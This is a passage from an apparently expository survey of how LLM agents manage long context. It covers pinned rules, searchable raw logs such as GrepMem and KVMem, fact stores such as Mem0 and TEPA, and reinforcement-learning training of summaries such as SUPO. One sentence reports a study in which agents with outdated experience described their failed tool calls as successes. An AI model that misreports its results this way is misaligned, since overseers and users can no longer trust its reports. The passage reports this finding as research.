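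Yue's instruction was meant to expire when she gave permission. If the harness keeps repeating "don't act until I tell you to" after that, the agent may refuse to do what she now wants, or learn to disregard the list. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but their extractor, as described, only adds entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar problem with stored facts. Once earlier facts had reversed, memory stores that only added entries did worse than having no memory, while removing the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured how often a pinned rule blocks something the user has since allowed.

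To catch a rule that arrives mid-task, a harness must keep checking for new ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues classify lines when the harness first stores them, and they say that a rule whose status depends on the conversation would need a classifier that runs during the session. Wang and colleagues' extractor runs throughout the session but reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent opens as a file, which is how Gamage's agents received theirs.

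The list of pinned rules can also become too long for the space available. In the 1.4% of configurations with the most rules and procedures, Zerhoudi and colleagues' method stopped with a warning 28% of the time because the pinned text didn't fit. Without the check that triggers this warning, the same configurations lost 57% of their rules on average while appearing to keep them all.

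## Searching the full record when it is needed

Pinning protects only the rules that somebody thought to pin. A more general safeguard is for the harness to keep a raw log, a word-for-word record of the full history, outside the context. The agent works in a small context and searches the log when it needs older information, which is called retrieval on demand. It can then recover details that a summary left out, but only if it realises that it needs them and knows how to search for them.

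### MemGPT and virtual memory

MemGPT, which Packer, Wooders and colleagues introduced in 2023, manages a language model's context the way an operating system manages memory. An operating system lets a program use more memory than the machine has by keeping some of the program's data in fast memory and the rest on disk, and moving data between them as the program needs it. In MemGPT, the context serves as the fast memory, and the model calls tools to move text between the context and outside storage.

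*Forget Freely, Grep Later* compares its method with its own version of MemGPT. In this version, the model has a notepad of up to 4,000 characters that always stays in the context. When the context reaches 70% of its limit, the harness warns the model to save anything it will need. At the limit, the harness removes the oldest messages until about half the window remains, and the model merges them into a running summary. The model can still search the removed messages and can also save passages in a separate archive.

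The analogy with an operating system fails when needed information has left the context. When a program requests a page that isn't in fast memory, the hardware detects this and the operating system fetches the page before the program continues. Nothing equivalent happens when a task requires a port number that is no longer in a language model's context, so the model can write the usual number instead and continue.

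### GrepMem, step by step

GrepMem, the method that *Forget Freely, Grep Later* proposes, does without the notepad and the archive. It takes its name from grep, a standard command for finding lines of text that match a pattern. It works as follows:

1. The harness appends every message, tool call and tool output to a plain text file, and never edits or deletes anything in it.
2. When the context approaches 28,672 tokens, the model writes a summary of its findings, the documents that support them, the approaches that failed and the next steps. The remaining 4,096 tokens of the 32,768-token window are for the model's output.
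3. The harness clears the context, puts back the instructions, the task and the summary, and adds a note that the earlier history is searchable. Only now does the model get the search tool.
4. The agent continues, and searches the file whenever it decides that it needs something the summary lacks.

The tool returns matching lines ten at a time, oldest first. Each match comes with its neighbouring lines and a label for the turn it came from. The tool can also return just the number of matches. The method doesn't need a second model or an index.

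One example in the paper involves an agent researching a Georgian composer. Its summary says that document doc_8812 contains a candidate whose birth year and conservatory it still has to verify. The agent opened that document at turn 4, but the text is no longer in its context. It searches the log for

`doc_8812|born in 19\d\d`

where the bar means "or" and each `\d` stands for a digit. Four lines match: an entry in some search results from turn 3, the first line of the document, a later line that gives the birth year as 1931, and the note in the summary. The tool also returns the line after the birth year, which says that the composer studied at the Tbilisi State Conservatory until 1954. One search has answered both questions. It worked because the summary preserved the document's identifier and the agent guessed how a biography would word a birth date.

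A search response goes at the end of the context, like any other tool output, so the cached text before it stays unchanged and the retrieved facts are where models tend to use them well. A response contains at most 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, which would cost about 2 cents to write to the cache at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

### When the log helps

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, separately with each of five strategies, rewarding it for correct final answers. They then tested it on three benchmarks. In ContextBench, the agent reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records or log lines and then answers 24 questions about them. In BCP-Multi, it gets three hard research questions at once. In AMA-Bench, which has two versions, it answers questions about recorded runs of other agents. In one version, the agent reads the run in pieces before it gets the questions.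 In the other, it has the questions from the start and can search the recorded run, whichever strategy it uses.

| Correct answers after training | Full history until the window is full | Masking | Summary | MemGPT version | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench, exact values | 0.0% | 20.7% | 13.9% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| ContextBench, log entries and counts | 0.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
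| BCP-Multi | 0.2% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| AMA-Bench, questions afterwards | 26.6% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| AMA-Bench, searchable run | 38.3% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |

GrepMem's advantage over summaries is largest on ContextBench because the model has to write each summary before it receives the questions. Any of the thousands of records might matter, and a short summary can't hold them all. If the agent had the 24 questions in advance, it could keep only the 24 answers.

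However, a late question isn't enough to make searching the full record much better than using summaries. The questions in the first version of AMA-Bench also come late, yet GrepMem beat summaries by only 0.9 points. Many of those questions are about causes or changes of state, which a summary usually records. The paper concludes that the gain depends more on whether the summary left out the necessary detail than on when the question arrives.

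The MemGPT version was just as good at finding exact values but answered only half the questions about log entries. Its search tool reports how many messages contain a phrase, and one message can hold many log lines, so it is poorly suited to counting them. It also used an average of 8.6 million tokens and 391 model calls per ContextBench stream, compared with 2.5 million and 154 for GrepMem.

GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries on BCP-Multi is less convincing. Before training, the agent with summaries scored 45.2% and the GrepMem agent scored 40.9%. Training raised the GrepMem agent's score to 46.9% but lowered the summary agent's to 38.1%. One evaluation earlier, the summary agent had still scored 42.9%. The best GrepMem agent therefore scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained agent with summaries.

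The ContextBench result doesn't depend on training in this way, since untrained GrepMem already scored 93.9% and 75.0% on the two tasks. But the tasks involve looking up exact keys, which is ideal for pattern search, and few real histories are so easy to search. Also, 15% of the training episodes were artificial streams like those in the tasks.

### Why a saved copy made no difference elsewhere

Salle and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with much stronger models. Their harness saved the whole history to a file before each compaction, and the summary gave the file's location. This helped none of the models and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench.

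The two results are compatible because the log was the only copy of the material on ContextBench, while PaperBench agents have their code, their results and the paper itself on disk. A saved history mostly duplicates what PaperBench agents can already reread. In the second version of AMA-Bench, every agent could also search the original material, and the four strategies that could continue past a full window finished within 2 points of one another.

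GrepMem's search tool is also easier to use than a history file. It returns a few labelled lines, whereas the file would hold about 160,000 tokens of messages and tool outputs at Salle and colleagues' lowest threshold. An agent that printed the whole file would immediately trigger another compaction. This might have contributed to GPT-5.3-Codex's lower score, as might a tendency to search when it wasn't useful. Untrained GrepMem had a similar problem on the research questions, where it scored 4.3 points lower than summaries alone. GPT-5.3-Codex's lower score could also be due to chance, since each PaperBench score is based on only about six runs.

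### Keyword search over chat logs

Assistants that talk to one person for months face the same choice. Many memory systems convert the conversations in advance into extracted facts, trees of summaries or graphs of linked entities. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this preparation is necessary. Their system, ReFind, leaves the messages as they are and lets the model search them by keyword.

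The model picks some search words, reads the results, saves useful passages as notes and tries again, for up to four rounds. A separate call then answers the question from the notes alone, so failed searches don't take up space in its context. The search has four features based on how people look for old messages:

- Each hit comes with the two turns before and after it.
- The model can limit the search to a range of dates.
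- Later searches skip conversations that the model has already seen.
- Turns rank higher if other turns in the same conversation also match.

For the last of these, a turn's score is

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where r₁ is the turn's own rank and r₂ is the rank of its conversation. A turn in eighth place from the best-matching conversation scores 0.0311. That puts it just ahead of the top-ranked turn if that turn comes from the tenth-best conversation, which scores 0.0307.

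ReFind averaged 58.2% across six question sets totaling 2,800 questions. The best system with a prepared structure, a graph-based one called HippoRAG 2, scored 53.2%. A single keyword search scored 48.8%, and giving the model the full history scored 41.1%. All of these used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the full-history score is a poor guide to how current models would do. Li and colleagues also took the competing scores from an earlier paper instead of running those systems again. On LongMemEval, which uses histories of many chat sessions, ReFind led HippoRAG 2 by 0.6 points, or about two questions out of 300. The results support the claim that a simple search can match these structures on questions with a specific answer in the log, but they are weaker evidence that it is better.

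Retrieval looked much worse in the branching conversations that Hu and colleagues studied, where fetching three or five similar turns was no better than keeping the last four. That method searched only once, using the user's new message as the query. In ReFind, the model can try another word when a search returns nothing, or use a name from one result in its next search.

### Codex with notes and searchable windows

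OpenAI introduced a commercial version of this design in September 2026, along with GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, the model can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. The earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can look up a requirement or test result that it didn't write down. *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, adds that the harness keeps the active context to a set size and that the model can start a new window itself.

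At launch the feature was experimental, and users had to switch it on in a configuration file. OpenAI wrote that it would become the default for Astra "in the coming weeks", but seems not to have announced the change by early December 2026. The launch page gives no scores for Codex with and without the feature, so its effect on long tasks is unknown.

Other harnesses already have much of what they would need for retrieval on demand. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a review of coding agents' source code, OpenHands shortens only the model's view of the history and never changes the underlying record. People can use that record to replay a session, but the agent would need a tool to search it.

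### When the agent doesn't know what it has lost

In the ten-step debugging example, the agent could search the log for "5432" and find that the old port number is still in backup.py. But at step 11 all the tests pass, and if backup.py isn't in the summary, the agent has no reason to search. Likewise, an agent that has forgotten a prohibition has no reason to look for it. Tests of retrieval mostly avoid this problem because the agent is given a question, which indicates that there is something to find.

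*Inside the Scaffold* describes a coding agent in which the model takes an extra turn after each summary to check whether critical information was lost. This could catch a missing requirement, but not a detail that only becomes important later.

A system can also retrieve old material without waiting for the agent to ask. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the keys and values that the model computed when it first read the history. It stores them in blocks of 32 tokens on the graphics card, in ordinary memory and on disk, and also keeps the average key of each block. At every step, it compares the queries of the new input with these averages, using the same kind of calculation as attention, and loads the highest-scoring blocks back into the context. The start of the history and the latest text always stay in the context.

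Each block then sits at a new position, but rotary position encoding would normally have built the old position into its keys. KVMem therefore stores the keys without the rotation and applies the rotation for the new position when it loads them. Unlike with a text search, the server doesn't have to process the old text again.

The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with a window of about 256,000 tokens. The three methods that shorten the history had between 32,000 and 100,000 tokens of context, depending on the test.

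| Correct answers or tasks completed | Summary | Summary and text search | KVMem | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S, about 115,000 tokens | 45.6% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| AgentLongBench, up to 256,000 | 15.8% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentLongBench, 512,000 | 22.5% | 54.0% | 53.0% | too long |
| AgentLongBench, 1 million | 32.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | too long |

KVMem needed less than a second before it could start answering in each of these tests. Text search needed between 11 and 39 seconds, not counting the time to write the summary. The summary baseline was weak, which partly explains its low scores. On the shorter AgentLongBench histories, keeping only the latest text scored 25.4%, compared with 15.8% for the summary. On the DeepSWE benchmark, where the agent carried out full software tasks instead of answering questions about a finished history, KVMem raised the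 success rate only from 43.8% to 48.4%. The gain was probably small in part because a coding agent can reread its files.

Storing keys and values also takes far more space than storing text. A history of 10 million tokens filled 324 gigabytes of disk and about 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while the text would take roughly 40 megabytes. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't add it.

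In *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) keep the text instead, partly because stored keys and values often expire before the next request. They cite a study of about 4,300 coding sessions in which users' thinking time made up 92% of the total time. While the agent works, their system, ReCAP, records how much attention each message receives and which earlier messages it draws on. When the user sends a new request, ReCAP searches the whole archive and selects messages using those records and any rare names, such as file or function names, that also occur in the request. It then adds the messages that the selected ones drew on. For example, if ReCAP selects a diagnosis, it can also bring back the error log behind it, even if it left that log out of the previous selection.

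This took no extra model calls, and on SWE-Together, a set of interactive coding tasks, it roughly halved the history in each call with results of similar quality. On the programming tasks from Laban and Hayashi's fragmented conversations, ReCAP outscored the full history by 19.8 points with one open model and 41.2 with another. ReCAP always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file, so much of this gain may come from removing the model's wrong early drafts rather than from retrieving old information.

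Neither system can reliably retrieve the search result needed in the backup.py example. Both select old text that relates to the current input, which in this case is a clean test report that has little to do with a search result from six steps earlier.

### Wrong words, old values and too many results

An agent can search for the right information and still not find it. For example, a pattern search for "database port" won't match the line `listen = 5433` in a configuration file. The description of GrepMem's tool recommends searching for exact strings that the agent has already seen, such as names, numbers and dates. After a compaction, though, the agent has only the strings that the summary preserved. If a log is available, a good summary should therefore keep file names and identifiers even where it drops the details, so that the agent can search for the rest. Training also seems to help.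 It raised GrepMem's accuracy on log entries and counts from 75.0% to 95.3%, and *Forget Freely, Grep Later* suggests better search patterns as one reason.

An outdated result is worse than an empty one because it gives the agent no sign that it should search again. A raw log keeps every old value, and GrepMem shows the oldest matches first. If the log mentions the port 15 times before somebody changes it and five times afterwards, the first page of ten results contains only the old number. The agent has to ask for the second page to learn that the port has changed.

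Two of the six tests that Li and colleagues used contain facts that change over time. ReFind correctly answered 62.7% of the questions about a single fact but only 8.8% of those that required combining several. No other system did better on the questions that combined facts, so the problem isn't specific to keyword search. A newer model than GPT-4o-mini might handle conflicting versions of a fact better.

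Broad searches create the opposite problem, because their results fill the context that compaction has just emptied. Ten maximum-length GrepMem responses would take up about half of the 28,672 tokens that trigger the next compaction. On the version of AMA-Bench with late questions, the agent searched about 19 times per recorded run and used 2.3 times as many tokens as with summaries alone, for the 0.9-point gain mentioned above.

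### Questions that need the whole record

Some questions about the record have no single line that answers them. For example, a user might ask which settings the agent changed during a long session and later changed back. The answer may depend on hundreds of steps, and no single search term will find them all.

Recursive Language Models, a method that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in 2025, can handle some questions of this kind. As Salle and colleagues describe it, the harness doesn't put the long input into the context at all. It stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it and to call itself on parts of it. For a record of a million tokens, the model could write something like this:

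```
changes = []
for part in split(record, 50000):
    changes += ask_model("List every change to a setting", part)
answer = find_reversals(changes)
```

The loop makes 20 calls of 50,000 tokens each, which together cover the whole record. Ordinary code then compares the 20 lists, so no single call has to hold everything. On OOLONG-Pairs, this approach did better than the GPT-5 agent with compaction, which failed almost completely. But it has to read the entire record for such a question, so it saves less than a search would.

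It also assumes that each part makes sense without the others. A debugging log might contain the remark "undid the last change, same error as before". If the change and the error are in the previous part, the model can't tell which setting the remark refers to. Guo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decomposition*, found that methods that break up a long input, including retrieval, helped on some datasets but did worse on documents whose passages depend strongly on one another. They propose estimating how strong that dependence is and using such methods only on documents they suit.

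They studied documents rather than agents' histories, but a debugging session can have the same property, since each attempt responds to the one before. An agent that needs to understand such a session may have to reload a long unbroken stretch of it. A large context window is useful for this, even if the agent normally works in a small part of it.

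## Storing extracted facts instead of the transcript

Many assistants that talk to the same person for months use a fact store, a database of short statements extracted from past conversations, instead of searching a raw log. A new session starts with an almost empty context, and the harness adds the few stored facts that best match the user's message.

### From Paris to Lyon

Suppose a user mentions in January that they live in Paris. On 15 June they write "we moved to Lyon last weekend", and in October they ask where they were living in spring. Mem0, an open-source fact store that Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe, would process these messages in four stages:

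1. After each pair of messages, a model extracts the statements that seem worth keeping, such as "lives in Paris".
2. A second model call compares each new statement with similar stored ones and decides whether to add, update or delete an entry.
3. The system stores each statement with a vector that represents its meaning.
4. When the user asks a question, the system fetches the statements with the closest vectors, and the model answers from those.

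The answer can get lost at any stage. "Lives in Paris" has no date, and "moved to Lyon last weekend" is little use without the date of the message. If the update replaces Paris with Lyon, the store no longer contains the right answer. If it keeps both, the model gets two cities with no indication of which came first. A stored statement also lacks the surrounding conversation, so the model can't check whether the user had moved or was only thinking about it. Finally, the lookup may return "lives in Lyon" and a remark about spring holidays instead of the Paris entry, because both resemble the question more closely.

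Researchers have found each of these errors in practice. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) describes a case where Mem0 kept a user's interest in "art-themed day trips" but not the dates of two museum visits. When asked how many days apart the visits were, the model answered zero instead of seven. Another user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still contained the old number.

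*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information 86–100% of the time. After a revision, Hermes also kept the outdated value in 27–47% of cases.

Lookup can fail even when the store contains the right fact. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most systems answered almost perfectly when asked for a fact directly. But when a question depended on the fact only indirectly, the fact reached the model in 0.8% to 12% of runs. One system could report a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, yet recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A user who tested the memory by asking about the allergy would therefore trust it too much.

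### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Developers of memory systems mostly report scores on two benchmarks. One of them, LoCoMo, has ten conversations, which are each spread over many sessions and average about 16,000 tokens. Its questions ask for a single fact, a combination of facts, a date or order of events, or something that also needs general knowledge. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used 1,986 questions, while Zhu and Wu used 1,540.

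LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 100,000 tokens. Three of its six question types ask about something in a single session, which can be something the user said, something the assistant said, or a preference. The others require combining sessions, working out dates, or using the latest version of a fact that changed. Some questions have no answer in the history, and the model should decline to answer them.

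A language model grades the answers on both benchmarks. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit borrowed their grading prompt from another memory project. Its instructions are to grade generously and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Read literally, that could let the model accept "Lyon" when the correct answer is "Paris", although the instructions for dates are stricter. The researchers had the model grade each answer three times and took the majority verdict.

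### Mem0 against the full history

In March 2026, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared Mem0 with giving the model the whole history. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in both cases. With Mem0, it received the 20 closest facts, which the smaller GPT-5-nano had extracted. They also tested gpt-oss-120b on the full history and added a third benchmark, PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers fit a user's preferences and personal details. The histories in PersonaMem v2 average 23,000 tokens.

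| Correct answers | Mem0, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |

The fact store was competitive on PersonaMem v2. It scored 7 points below the same model with the full history and slightly above gpt-oss-120b. Stable preferences are easy to write down as separate facts. On the other two benchmarks, the fact store was 33 to 35 points behind.

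Part of that gap comes from this setup. The extraction prompt restricted GPT-5-nano to the user's messages, so the store would usually lack answers to questions about what the assistant had said. A stronger extractor would probably also have kept more. However, GPT-5-mini was set to reason more when it answered from Mem0's facts than when it read the full history, which should have favoured Mem0.

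### When the fact store becomes cheaper

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also compared costs. With the full history, the first question costs C₁ and each later one costs C₂, because the provider has cached the history. The fact store costs W to build and R for each question. The totals for N questions are

full history: C₁ + (N − 1)·C₂

fact store: W + N·R.

For a LongMemEval history, C₁ is $0.0265, C₂ is $0.0036, W is $0.0437 and R is $0.0013. The full history is still slightly cheaper after nine questions, but after ten it has cost $0.0588 and the fact store $0.0568. After 20, the fact store is 26% cheaper. The break-even point is 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and nine for one of 500,000. It hardly changes beyond 100,000 tokens because the costs of building the store and reading the history both grow in proportion to the history's length.

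The formula assumes the cache never expires, which is unrealistic for someone who comes back once a day. If every question cost the full $0.0265, the fact store would be cheaper from the second question on.

The calculation also leaves out accuracy. On LongMemEval, the fact store answered only 49% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full history, though the paper calls the loss of accuracy modest. With the cache intact, the full history costs less per correct answer until about the 37th question. If wrong answers do harm, even this comparison is too favorable to the fact store.

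### Scores above 90%

Zhu and Wu of Zero Labs, which makes Agent Zero Memory, have since reported much higher scores of 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo. Their system stores much more than a list of extracted facts. It keeps a timeline of events, a graph that links people and projects to those events, and a set of curated notes. It searches all three at the same time and can open the original messages when the notes aren't enough.

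The rival scores they list are 94.87% for Mastra and 91.4% for Hindsight on LongMemEval, and 92.5% for Mem0 on LoCoMo. These published figures apparently come mostly from the systems' own developers, and each used a different test setup. Agent Zero's lead over Mastra is fewer than four questions out of 500, from a single run with the best of eight models. Mastra is also closer to compaction than to a typical fact store, because it compresses the history into a dated log of tens of thousands of tokens that always stays in the context.

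Such scores are barely comparable across tests. Mem0 has 92.5% on LoCoMo in this list but 57.7% in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test. The two tests may have used different versions of Mem0, as well as different models, questions and grading.

Zhu and Wu report no test of the same model with the full history, so it is unknown how much their memory system adds. They argue that the memory matters more than the model because the eight models' scores on LongMemEval differ by only 3.4 points. But on LoCoMo, the scores range from 81.1% with GPT-5.4-mini to 93.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.

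*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares each of 11 memory systems, though not Mem0 or Agent Zero, with the full history and with plain retrieval, which searches unprocessed pieces of the transcript. The table shows part of the paper's LongMemEval results.

| What the model receives | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Full history | 68.4% | 84.0% |
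| Memories from the best of the 11 systems | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Transcript pieces from two rounds of search | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Only the passages with the answer | 84.6% | 92.8% |

Nine of the 11 systems beat the full history with Qwen, but none did with GPT-5.6 Luna, although two equalled it. None of the 11 matched two-round plain retrieval with either model. Most of the GPT-5.6 Luna figures are based on only 100 questions, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

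The scores also depend heavily on the test setup. In the KVMem tests described earlier, the same Qwen model with the full history scored 18 points higher on this benchmark than it does in this table.

The 11 systems answered some questions that plain retrieval missed, but they missed more that plain retrieval answered. He and colleagues traced individual facts from the transcript into the stores. MemoryOS preserved 98% of them completely, but Memory-R2 only 73%. Even intact facts could become harder to find because the system had split them across several entries, mixed them with unrelated material or reworded them.

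When the researchers also searched the original transcript and ranked both sets of results together, the score of one system, SimpleMem, rose from 73.6% to 82.8% with Qwen. Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Organize then Retrieve*, likewise link each structured note to the raw record behind it. They report that their trained search agent beat every baseline on LongMemEval, including those with no limit on context, using 1% to 16% as many tokens. Both results suggest that a fact store works better as an index to the transcript than as a replacement for it.

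LongMemEval and LoCoMo no longer require long-term memory, because a LongMemEval history takes up about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's context window and a LoCoMo conversation less than 2%. Their questions about dates and changed facts are still useful tests of reading, but a high score doesn't show that a system could handle ten years of conversations. On some memory benchmarks, He and colleagues scored over 50% with a search that looks only for the question's rarest words. Their results on MINT-Eval, which contains many similar facts that are easy to confuse, leave more room for improvement. Two memory systems beat plain retrieval there by 3 to 4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, but using the full history still did best, at 39.7%.

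### When the facts change

An agent with stored facts can do worse than one with no memory once those facts have reversed. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each type of task. The agent stored the tools that had worked, and then the accepted tools changed without notice. The table shows success rates after this reversal, over 50 runs.

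| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only: keeps every entry | 21.0% |
| Last write wins: a new success replaces the old entry | 21.0% |
| TEPA: withdraws contradicted entries | 95.0% |

The append-only store did worse than no memory because it kept returning the old tool. Replacing entries didn't help either, because the agent recorded only successes, so it had to find the new tool before it could replace the old one.

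TEPA counts how often later evidence has supported (s) and contradicted (f) each entry. It withdraws the entry when

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

falls below 0.3, after at least five observations. An entry with ten successes would need 25 contradictions to reach that point, so a second rule also withdraws it when its recent success rate falls below 34%. The entry moves to an archive that ordinary lookups don't search.

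Programs with fixed rules made the choices in this experiment. A language model might notice repeated failures and try something else. But *Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar effect with six language models. When a tool changed without notice and its documentation was incomplete, agents with successful experience did worse than agents without any, and reported their failures as successes. Having the agent check the result reliably solved this, but required extra model calls. Version labels and pointers to the documentation did not reliably solve the problem.

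In another test by Zhou and colleagues, users' preferences reversed. After the reversal, the append-only store scored 13.8%, an agent with no memory scored 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them scored 87.2%. Over the whole test, that version was statistically no better than no memory, so its main benefit was avoiding the harm caused by the append-only store.

Simple overwriting works when the user states the new fact outright. On a set of short fact updates, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while the append-only store scored 58.3%. But overwriting deletes the old value, so the system can tell the user in Lyon where they live now but not where they lived in spring. TEPA's archive would still contain Paris, but the normal lookup would not return it. To answer questions about the past, a system needs to store the old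 value with the period when it was true.

Zep, another memory system, does this by marking an outdated link in its graph as invalid instead of deleting it. This takes a lot of processing. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement that Zep needed over 600,000 tokens to store one LoCoMo conversation, nearly 40 times the length of an average one. They call the measurement independent, but it comes from Mem0's developers, who compete with Zep.

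Dates don't help if the user never mentions the change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) argues that an agent can then tell whether a stored fact is still true only by checking the outside world when it needs the fact. Each check takes extra work, so checking makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo. For example, sending a parcel to the old flat in Paris is harder to correct than naming the wrong city in a chat.

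### Notes that the agent writes itself

An agent can also keep its own notes in files and reread them later, instead of relying on a separate extraction system. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to persistent files improved the model's performance in Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times as often.

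The announcement doesn't give either model's score with or without the files, so readers can't tell whether the gain was large. It does suggest that the value of a memory depends on how well the model chooses what to write down. According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), this choice is difficult because Claude has to make it before it knows what will come next.

In an experiment with the video game Pokémon Red, models differed widely in what they chose to record. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. It wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one of the game's badges. Fable 5, the newer model, kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives the newer model's total as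 ten files. The models also differ in how well they play, so the notes explain only part of this result. Telling the model to record only its failures made the memory less useful than letting it decide what to record.

Automatically extracted memories don't always help coding agents. In *MemoSync* (2026), developers whose agents extracted memories automatically scored 47.7% over four sessions, compared with about 50% for an agent working alone without memory. Developers who confirmed what the agent stored and when each memory applied scored 59.8%. The agent working alone had only one attempt, and the researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

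Notes can also be wrong from the start. In one of Anthropic's game runs, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and then walked in circles because it relied on the note. Anthropic's remedy, which it calls dreaming, is to have the model use idle time to reread old session logs and correct its notes. Claude found the error by comparing the note with the original log, and then got past that part of the game.

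## Training models to manage their own context

Dreaming corrects notes after the model has written them, but developers can also train a model to keep the right information in the first place. During training, the model attempts a task many times, writes or selects its own memory in each attempt, and continues from it. Reinforcement learning makes the choices from successful attempts more likely, so developers don't have to specify what a good summary contains.

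### The credit problem

Most of the methods below build on an algorithm called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successes and lowers it for every token in the failures.

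Suppose the agent's summary at step 10 leaves out port 5433, and the agent fails at step 80 because it can't connect. Training assigns −0.6 to every token in that attempt, including those from 70 steps of sensible work. If another attempt keeps the port number but fails for an unrelated reason, training discourages its good summary too. Over many attempts these errors average out, because summaries with the port number lead to success more often. But the signal for any one detail is weak, so learning to keep it can take many attempts.

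Averaging can't help with anything the reward doesn't measure. If the reward comes from a test suite, a summary that drops the instruction "don't touch the backup folder" gets the same reward as one that keeps it.

### SUPO: learning to write summaries

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SUPO, which trains a model's tool use and summaries together. At each step, the model receives the task, its last summary and everything since then, and normally makes a tool call. When the context reaches 95% of the limit, the harness prompts the model to write a summary as its next action. The model then continues from the task and that summary alone.

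For training, a run with two summaries becomes three conversations. Each starts with the task and, after the first, the previous summary. The first two end with a new summary. All three receive the run's final reward, so a summary's reward depends on what the agent later did with it. Each conversation fits in the context window, and ordinary training software can process it.

SUPO doesn't try to identify which summary or action determined a run's outcome, but two other design choices improved its results. First, it computes advantages over whole runs. If one run succeeds over three conversations and three others fail after one conversation each, the success has an advantage of 1.7 when counted by run. When counted by conversation, three of the six are successes and the advantage falls to 1.0, so long successes get less credit. Second, SUPO ignores runs that reach the step or summary limit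 without an answer, since punishing them would also discourage good summaries in long runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, the full method scored 53%, compared with 49% when counting by conversation and 44% when unfinished runs weren't ignored.

In one example, the model had to count the pairs of students in a list where the later student is taller, checking one pair at a time. Before training, its summary gave a count of 28 but not the last pair it had checked, so the next context had no record of where to resume. After training, a summary gave a count of 41 and named (5, 7) as the next pair, which is correct for that list.

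The table compares SUPO with GRPO on a full history that stops when the window is full. The coding results come from a 2026 poster by Lu and colleagues.

| After training | Full history | SUPO |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGym (puzzles solved through function calls) | 44.5%, one window of 32,000 tokens | 47.7%, up to eight of 4,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.0%, one of 64,000 | 53.0%, up to three of 64,000 |
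| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0%, one of 32,000 | 55.0%, up to ten of 32,000 |

Only CodeGym gives both methods the same total number of tokens, and SUPO's lead there is four problems out of 128. In the other two tests, SUPO could work for much longer and made almost three times as many tool calls as the full-history agent, so some of its lead comes from having more tokens to work with. Allowing more summaries than in training raised its BrowseComp-Plus score to 60.0%. GrepMem, described earlier, extends SUPO with a searchable log.

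Other methods try to assign credit more precisely. In *ECHO* (2026), the agent selects up to eight old turns to carry forward instead of writing a summary. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), ECHO gives credit to the turns that the agent selected in successful runs. A useless turn can still receive credit, because an agent can succeed while carrying it.

### Context-Folding: keeping only the outcome of a subtask

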